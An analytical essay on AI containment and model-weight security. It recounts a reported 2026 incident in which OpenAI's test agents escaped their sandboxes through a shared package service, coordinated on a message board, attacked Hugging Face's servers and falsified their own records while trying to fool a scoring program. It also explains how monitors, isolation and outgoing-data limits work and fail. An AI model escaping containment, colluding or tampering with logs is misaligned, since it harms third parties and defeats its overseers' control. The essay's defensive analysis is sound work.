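A search can find an unlisted channel without any intelligence. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a program that tried out circuits made from ten transistors and kept varying the ones that scored best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial.

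The scoring partly explains this, since it rewarded a strong output even if the output was noise. But some of the successful oscillators depended on things outside the circuit. Several stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply. The oscillators also didn't work in simulation, although the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits.

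The experiment is good evidence that a search judged only by its results may use a channel nobody thought of, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Bird and Layzell deliberately dropped the usual rules that make circuits predictable, and their search could rewire the hardware directly. A model on an ordinary computer has much less freedom of this kind. The radio also received signals but did not send any.

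The other example involves a virtual machine monitor, software that many companies rely on to keep virtual computers apart when they share one physical machine. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a monitor written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents memory corruption. A program that controls hardware needs some operations that the language can't check, and the flaw was in one of those. It let a virtual computer write to the host machine's memory.

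An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host, but Mythos Preview, which had escaped a web browser's sandbox, could not build a working exploit to escape this barrier. The flaw was a new instance of a very old class, in software written in a language meant to exclude that class.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's sandboxes failed to contain its models that summer. The company was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities. Each copy of a model worked as an agent with its own sandbox, a virtual computer that carried out its actions. OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Their only permitted route out was an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI (2026) at first called this setup a "highly isolated environment".

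The package service was much less isolated. Many sandboxes used the same copy of it, and it could reach the internet to fetch packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to the service on 20 April, and on 8 May one tried and failed to reach the internet through it. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

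An alert on 27 June led staff to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They then closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up another message board and found another way onto the internet.

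Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

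Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after agents had also attacked its internal systems, and the company connected the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

The tests accidentally gave the agents a reason to attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The attack didn't improve their scores because OpenAI's version didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

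### Whether the incident involved a new attack class

The public record of the incident shows no new attack class. The agents found several zero-days, but these look like new instances of known classes. Willison (2026) noted that the package service's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a flaw in which the company's software ran code hidden in a dataset's settings. The flaw is related to SQL injection, and Hugging Face fixed it in its own product. The agents also used an already public Linux flaw for one step inside OpenAI's network.

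Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face wrote that once the agent was inside, it followed "a standard escalation shape". OpenAI referred to "novel attack paths" in its first statement, but a path can be new even if every step on it is of a known kind. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

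The message board fits one of Lampson's three categories, storage that a confined program can write to and another program can read. OpenAI also broke his rule that any program a confined program calls must itself be confined unless it is trustworthy, because the agents could call a service that was neither confined nor trustworthy.

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. In its tests, OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would not pool their discoveries, but they did. The remedies are familiar, such as giving each run its own storage, so the attack doesn't count as a new class by the rule used here.

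METR's investigation could have missed an unusual technique. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR marked. Still, the agents under investigation had little need for a new attack class while known ones were working.

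### Defences that don't depend on the kind of attack

A developer can't write a specific defence against an unknown attack class, but some measures limit harm whatever the attack method. Each relies on its own assumption. The table gives a judgement of how well each measure would have worked against the historical classes if nobody had known about them.

| Defence | What it assumes | Classes that would have got past it |
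|---|---|---|
| Fewer interfaces | Defenders know every interface, and the remaining ones are sound | Spectre and Meltdown, Rowhammer, timing, power analysis, radiated signals |
| Physical separation | Nothing that crosses the gap carries information | Radiated signals, and power analysis if somebody can measure the supply |
| Unlike layers | No single failure defeats every layer | Spectre, if every layer uses an affected processor; request smuggling, if two layers read the same data differently |
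| Detecting effects | The attack changes something that defenders watch | Radiated signals, power analysis, many timing attacks, and Spectre and Meltdown while they are reading data |
| Limits on reach | The remaining boundaries hold | Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer, for anything on the same machine |

Buffer overflows, format string attacks and SQL injection would have worked through any interface that led to a vulnerable program. Code reuse would have helped an attacker who had already found a memory flaw. None would automatically have defeated the other four defences. Differential cryptanalysis would have mattered only if a barrier relied on a weak cipher.

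#### Fewer interfaces

Removing an interface stops every attack that needs it. The Morris worm could not have used fingerd on a machine that didn't run fingerd. Hardware attacks are harder to avoid this way, because a program can't run without a processor and memory.

Counting interfaces can also be misleading. OpenAI's sandboxes had very few, but one of them led to a large, complicated service with its own internet connection.

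In October 2026, Anthropic took the more drastic step of suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites during tests and internal use. Suspending access helps even if nobody has worked out every way a model might misuse a website, but it makes the tests less like the conditions in which people will use the model.

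#### Physical separation

Putting a model on its own machine, with no network connection, would have stopped Spectre and Meltdown from reading other people's data and Rowhammer from changing it, because those attacks need shared hardware. Isolation would not have stopped Bell's engineers from reading the Signal Corps's messages from across Varick Street, but that attack relied on recording equipment somebody had set up there. A contained model that leaked a signal would also need a receiver, so this kind of escape would be much harder for a system acting alone.

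People are a harder connection to secure. Someone has to bring data to an isolated machine and take answers away, and may do what the answers recommend. Persuading people is an old attack, and physical distance doesn't prevent it. In July, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another agent objected.

#### Unlike layers

Several barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a system has three layers, and each has a 10% chance of failing for reasons of its own. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in a thousand. Now add a 2% chance that some assumption shared by all three is false. The total becomes

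0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly change it. The inputs are invented, but they show why a new attack class is particularly dangerous to layered defences. It can make layers fail together that had always failed separately.

Meltdown apparently did not affect AMD's processors, so a barrier that used both Intel and AMD chips would have had some protection from it, though not from Spectre. Variety also adds a risk, because different machines can interpret the same input differently, which request smuggling exploits.

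OpenAI had more than one layer of containment in July. One agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but separate network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got around those controls through the package service. OpenAI has since added independent network restrictions at two levels and removed that service from the sandboxes. It now tells other companies never to assume that any single control is fully robust.

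#### Detecting effects

Defenders can look for the results of an attack, such as an unexplained administrator account, without recognising the method. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July both worked roughly this way. But noticing an effect helps little unless somebody understands what it means, and the staff who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

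OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

Records can be unreliable too. The agents tried to falsify their own records, and METR found that they had succeeded on a small scale in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Logs are better evidence when the monitored system can't write to them.

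Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action in real time if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts from recent tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox to reach outside resources, although models had made use of various mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes. Such mistakes are probably a more common problem than unknown attack classes.

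An attack that only reads information may leave nothing to detect. Nobody at the Signal Corps could have told from the cipher machines that Bell's engineers were listening. Detection is more promising when the attacker uses what they have learned.

#### Limits on reach

In *Vulnerability Finding*, Shostack advises engineers to assume that a working exploit exists for every program they run, and to put boundaries around smaller and smaller areas. A developer can then decide what an attacker should find inside a boundary without having to predict how the attacker will get in.

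At Hugging Face, the agents used an injection flaw to get onto a machine that processed datasets. They then collected credentials and used them to move into several internal clusters. A new attack class might have got them onto the first machine just as well, but neither method would have given them credentials that weren't on it.

Limiting a model's access to valuable things would have held up best against the historical attack classes. Spectre can read a secret from memory on the same machine, but not one that the owner keeps on another machine. These limits still depend on boundaries between machines, which a flaw in the software on both sides could defeat. A developer may also find that a model with access to nothing valuable can't do the work it was built for.

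### A barrier that will not last

The fourth premise therefore holds much more for some kinds of containment than for others. A new class like Spectre would defeat containment that relied on one processor to isolate a model from everything else, but one like SQL injection would be more likely to defeat a single component, and the damage would depend on what that component could reach.

Developers have good reasons not to rely on any of this against a much smarter system. The July agents got out with familiar kinds of attack, so a more capable system might not need a new one. If it did, the list of channels to block would probably be incomplete, as Lampson expected. Even seL4's proofs hold only if their hardware model includes every relevant leak. If computers are a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense, people can't list all of such a system's options beforehand. OpenAI had tested and validated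 the sandbox that failed, and more testing can't solve the problem because every test uses an attacker that already exists.

A barrier can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Sixty days passed between the first note in the package service and the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI used that time poorly, but it had several chances to find out what was happening. Lampson noted in 1973 that a misbehaving program may be caught because it tries to get out.

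The failed containment also produced unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning that METR's team studied. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It found that training had rewarded some of the same kinds of cheating, and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

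Such evidence is easiest to get from systems that are bad at hiding. The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, crashed the service they depended on and reused the same accounts. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic reported further, though much milder, misbehaviour less than two months later. But a system clever enough to discover a new attack class could also be clever enough to hide it, and then its developer could learn very little from a period without incidents.

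## What unknown attack classes mean for protecting model weights

A new attack class would need to work only once against model weights. A developer can repair a sandbox after a model escapes from it, but can't recover a stolen copy of the weights, which the thief can run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

### RAND's five levels

Much of the later work on this problem starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists 38 attack vectors, or ways somebody could get the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover.

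RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five kinds of attacker was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as mathematical averages.

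Each kind of attacker has a matching security level (SL), meaning the protection needed to stop it.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | 2 |
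| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state support | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, state support | 8 |

RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. For example, eight of the attack vectors seemed infeasible for the first three kinds of attacker but feasible for states.

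The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but much less about states. Some thought SL3 would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because they disagreed so much, the top two levels are best read as informed guesses. RAND also judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

### Attacks the experts did not know about

RAND included an attack vector only if it found evidence of real use or if experts vouched for it, so its list can't contain an attack that none of them had heard of. RAND assumes that other vectors exist that are "as yet unknown to security experts", particularly ones held by states. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

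RAND supports the assumption with cases in which states held new attacks years or decades before anyone else. The clearest are differential cryptanalysis and the interception of radio signals from cipher machines. Most of the others are weaker evidence about new attack classes. For instance, the NSA reportedly had EternalBlue for years before the public learned of it, but it exploited one particular flaw in Windows. The two clearest cases began before 1975, when there was little public research on either subject, so they don't show how often this happens now.

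Others can also acquire an attack from its discoverer before it becomes public. According to RAND, Chinese hackers acquired one of the NSA's exploits and used it at least four years before its public discovery.

RAND's list should still go out of date more slowly than a list of flaws would. A new side channel, for example, would probably fit under the list's single "side-channel attacks" vector. From SL3 upwards, RAND also advises defenders to assume that attackers have abilities nobody expected, so it asks for security layers that would each hold if all the others failed. But even eight layers can fail together if they share a false assumption.

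### What has changed since 2024

SL5 now has a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights are held in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and may run only signed and tested code. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so one supplier's mistake should not expose the traffic.

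Some of what the draft calls for doesn't exist yet. Makers of commercial AI chips don't try to protect their chips against physical attack, and nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden instructions. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Anthropic's commitments are more modest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. Its own plan for that stage is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that work on two of these projects had begun by April.

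Anthropic's existing protections are meant for weaker opponents. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, the same month it changed its policy so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments. Anthropic describes them the same way, and argues that if one company stopped to meet a high standard while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The public roadmap sensibly leaves out details that might help an attacker, so outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's progress and have to take much of the security on trust.

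### A state's head start for a small group

RAND's attacker categories combine resources and advanced knowledge, which used to go together. Only the top category has expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. But the search that found the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in computing and needed no specialist in that branch of cryptography. An attacker in RAND's third category, with a budget of $1 million, could pay for about ten searches of that size.

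If such a group gains an ability that only states had before, then under RAND's rule the measures against it belong at SL3 instead of SL4 or SL5. RAND warned that its scores described 2024 and that some could change substantially. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's work on model weights, now expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

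Flaws of known kinds will probably cause this shift before new classes do. RAND explains that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because the attacker with 50 can break through monitoring software and a few layers of defence. Two layers at SL3 were meant for attackers with only occasional access to zero-days. After a year in which AI systems found thousands of flaws, a small group with a strong model could plausibly have dozens of zero-days.

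A model can't give a criminal group everything a state has, such as legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or an agent who joined the company years ago. Models may also make it harder for a state to keep its head start, since more people can search for the same attack. But attackers who steal a developer's best model also get a means of finding new attacks.

### When the model is the thief

RAND's 2024 work is about people who steal weights. Its measures against insiders include background checks, the threat of prosecution and a 20-person limit on who can make copies. None of these has an obvious equivalent for a model.

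Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the system as a distinct form of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat, but they expect defences against states to also protect against much of it.

They are probably right. A model doesn't automatically have access to its own weights as a file, because separate software loads them and passes on the model's answers. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and a developer can apply the same rule to a model. The SL5 draft also places experiments by AI models outside the weight enclaves. An attack like Spectre would be most dangerous if a developer ignored this advice and let a model's programs share a processor with the software that handles the weights.

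Unlike an outside thief, the model has legitimate work to do inside, which gives it one advantage. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips can't prevent someone from combining permitted operations into a theft. The model may also help produce the evidence that it is safe. Anthropic recommends treating key evidence as suspect once AI systems do much of the research, in case those systems have manipulated it.

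### Limiting how much data can leave

However thieves get in, they have to get the weights out, and the weights are large. The time this takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes (1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits) takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second and about 185 days at one megabit a second.

Limiting outgoing bandwidth works the same way whether the thief used a stolen password, an unknown attack class or the model itself. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example with a cable that can't carry more data, so that no software flaw can raise it. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit for the same reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also includes controls on outgoing bandwidth.

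A thief may need to steal much less data than the full set of weights. Models often still work well when each weight is stored less precisely, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 2 terabytes | Time to take a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
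| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month, RAND's ceiling for an isolated SL5 network | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the weights a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 2 years |

The SL5 ceiling looks looser than SL4's, but it also covers drives and documents that people carry out, and SL5 keeps all the SL4 measures.

Slowing a thief down helps only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents misused its package service for about two months before staff closed the routes they knew about. In those two months, a thief with a one-megabit-per-second connection could have taken the smaller file three times.

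RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 3,200 characters of plain text a second, enough to serve roughly 50 people at once at ten words a second each. That may be enough for a research group using an unreleased model, but not for a popular chatbot. A company could run many separate installations with a limit on each, but a thief who broke into 40 of them could take a different part of the model from each and have all of it in six months.

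#### Paths without a limit

A limit covers only the paths where somebody has installed it, so it doesn't protect a forgotten backup on another server or stop somebody from carrying out a drive in their pocket. Isolated networks are also less isolated than their owners intend. One expert told RAND that on many Secret and Top Secret networks, tests detect about 300 unintended communications a year.

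Data can leave a computer by paths that don't look like connections. Researchers have made a computer's memory send Wi-Fi signals and used its internal speaker to transmit data as ultrasound. Many experts think such channels are too slow for stealing weights. At one bit per second, sending two terabytes would take about 500,000 years.

But a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to steal. The key is useful to anyone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues propose moving large files between buildings on encrypted drives. A transfer limit designed to protect terabytes of data doesn't protect a key, so its owner has to guard it in other ways.

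A competitor may not need the weights either. It can train a new model to imitate the existing model's answers, which is called distillation. The company sells those answers, so they can pass through any limit that leaves the product usable. In a related attack, researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether this could be taken further, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

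### Ideas are harder to protect than weights

An AI company also has to protect what it knows about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, applies the earlier method to techniques and design know-how. It lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. Six of the vectors are specific to ideas, including reading over somebody's shoulder, questioning former employees and drawing information out of staff in conversation.

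An idea is too small for its size to protect it. A page of explanation has about 3,000 characters, so it would get through even the SL4 limit in about a second. An idea could also leak in casual conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop thought somebody could have given away the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most large language models, at a party.

Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. Using a stolen idea requires enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it, but a group that has these can use the idea in every model it builds afterwards. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

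Unknown attack classes matter less for protecting ideas than for protecting weights, because the known ways to steal ideas already work well. The experts rated some of these routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, which limits the damage from a leak whatever its cause.

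AI makes secrets harder to protect. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show one team another team's secrets. A model that has learned its developer's methods could reveal them in a short message, even if its weights are too large to get past the limit on outgoing data.

A company whose model finds a new attack class has to keep the details secret while others prepare their defences, but a description of the attack is short and easy to leak. For example, the details of the DNS flaw that Kaminsky found leaked within two weeks of the patches' release.

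### What stronger protection costs

The first drawback of stricter security is that it slows work down. At SL3, sensitive actions wait for a security review, and at SL4 a change to the software that handles the weights waits at least a day. Much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research doesn't meet SL3, because it gives its users full access to the weights. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to find out whether it is dangerous. Rules meant to prevent theft could therefore slow research into whether a model would steal its own weights.

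Stronger protection also makes a model less useful. A company can't sell access to a model on a network with no outside connections, and RAND thought SL5 for public products needed more research. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Even that company might have to give up training one model across several sites, because so much data would have to move between them on physical drives.

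A company loses the most openness when it tries to protect ideas. At the two highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of what staff publish, limits on foreign travel and, at the highest, living quarters on site. These rules would make it harder for researchers to learn from outsiders and for outsiders to check a company's claims. The RAND team doesn't try to decide which ideas deserve this treatment. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer keep them secret.

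Experts in the 2026 study disagreed about whether shielded rooms and soundproofing are worth the cost. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted their value, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential. Both groups may be reasoning well from what they have seen, since intelligence officers know of attacks that have never become public. That knowledge gives the intelligence officers' view some extra weight, although outsiders can't examine the evidence for it.

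Developers have to choose defenses before a new attack class appears, because chipmakers need years to add security features and a shielded facility takes years to build. Spectre and Meltdown, by contrast, became public within months of their discovery. Limiting outgoing data is one of the cheaper first steps, at least for unreleased models that only a company's staff use.
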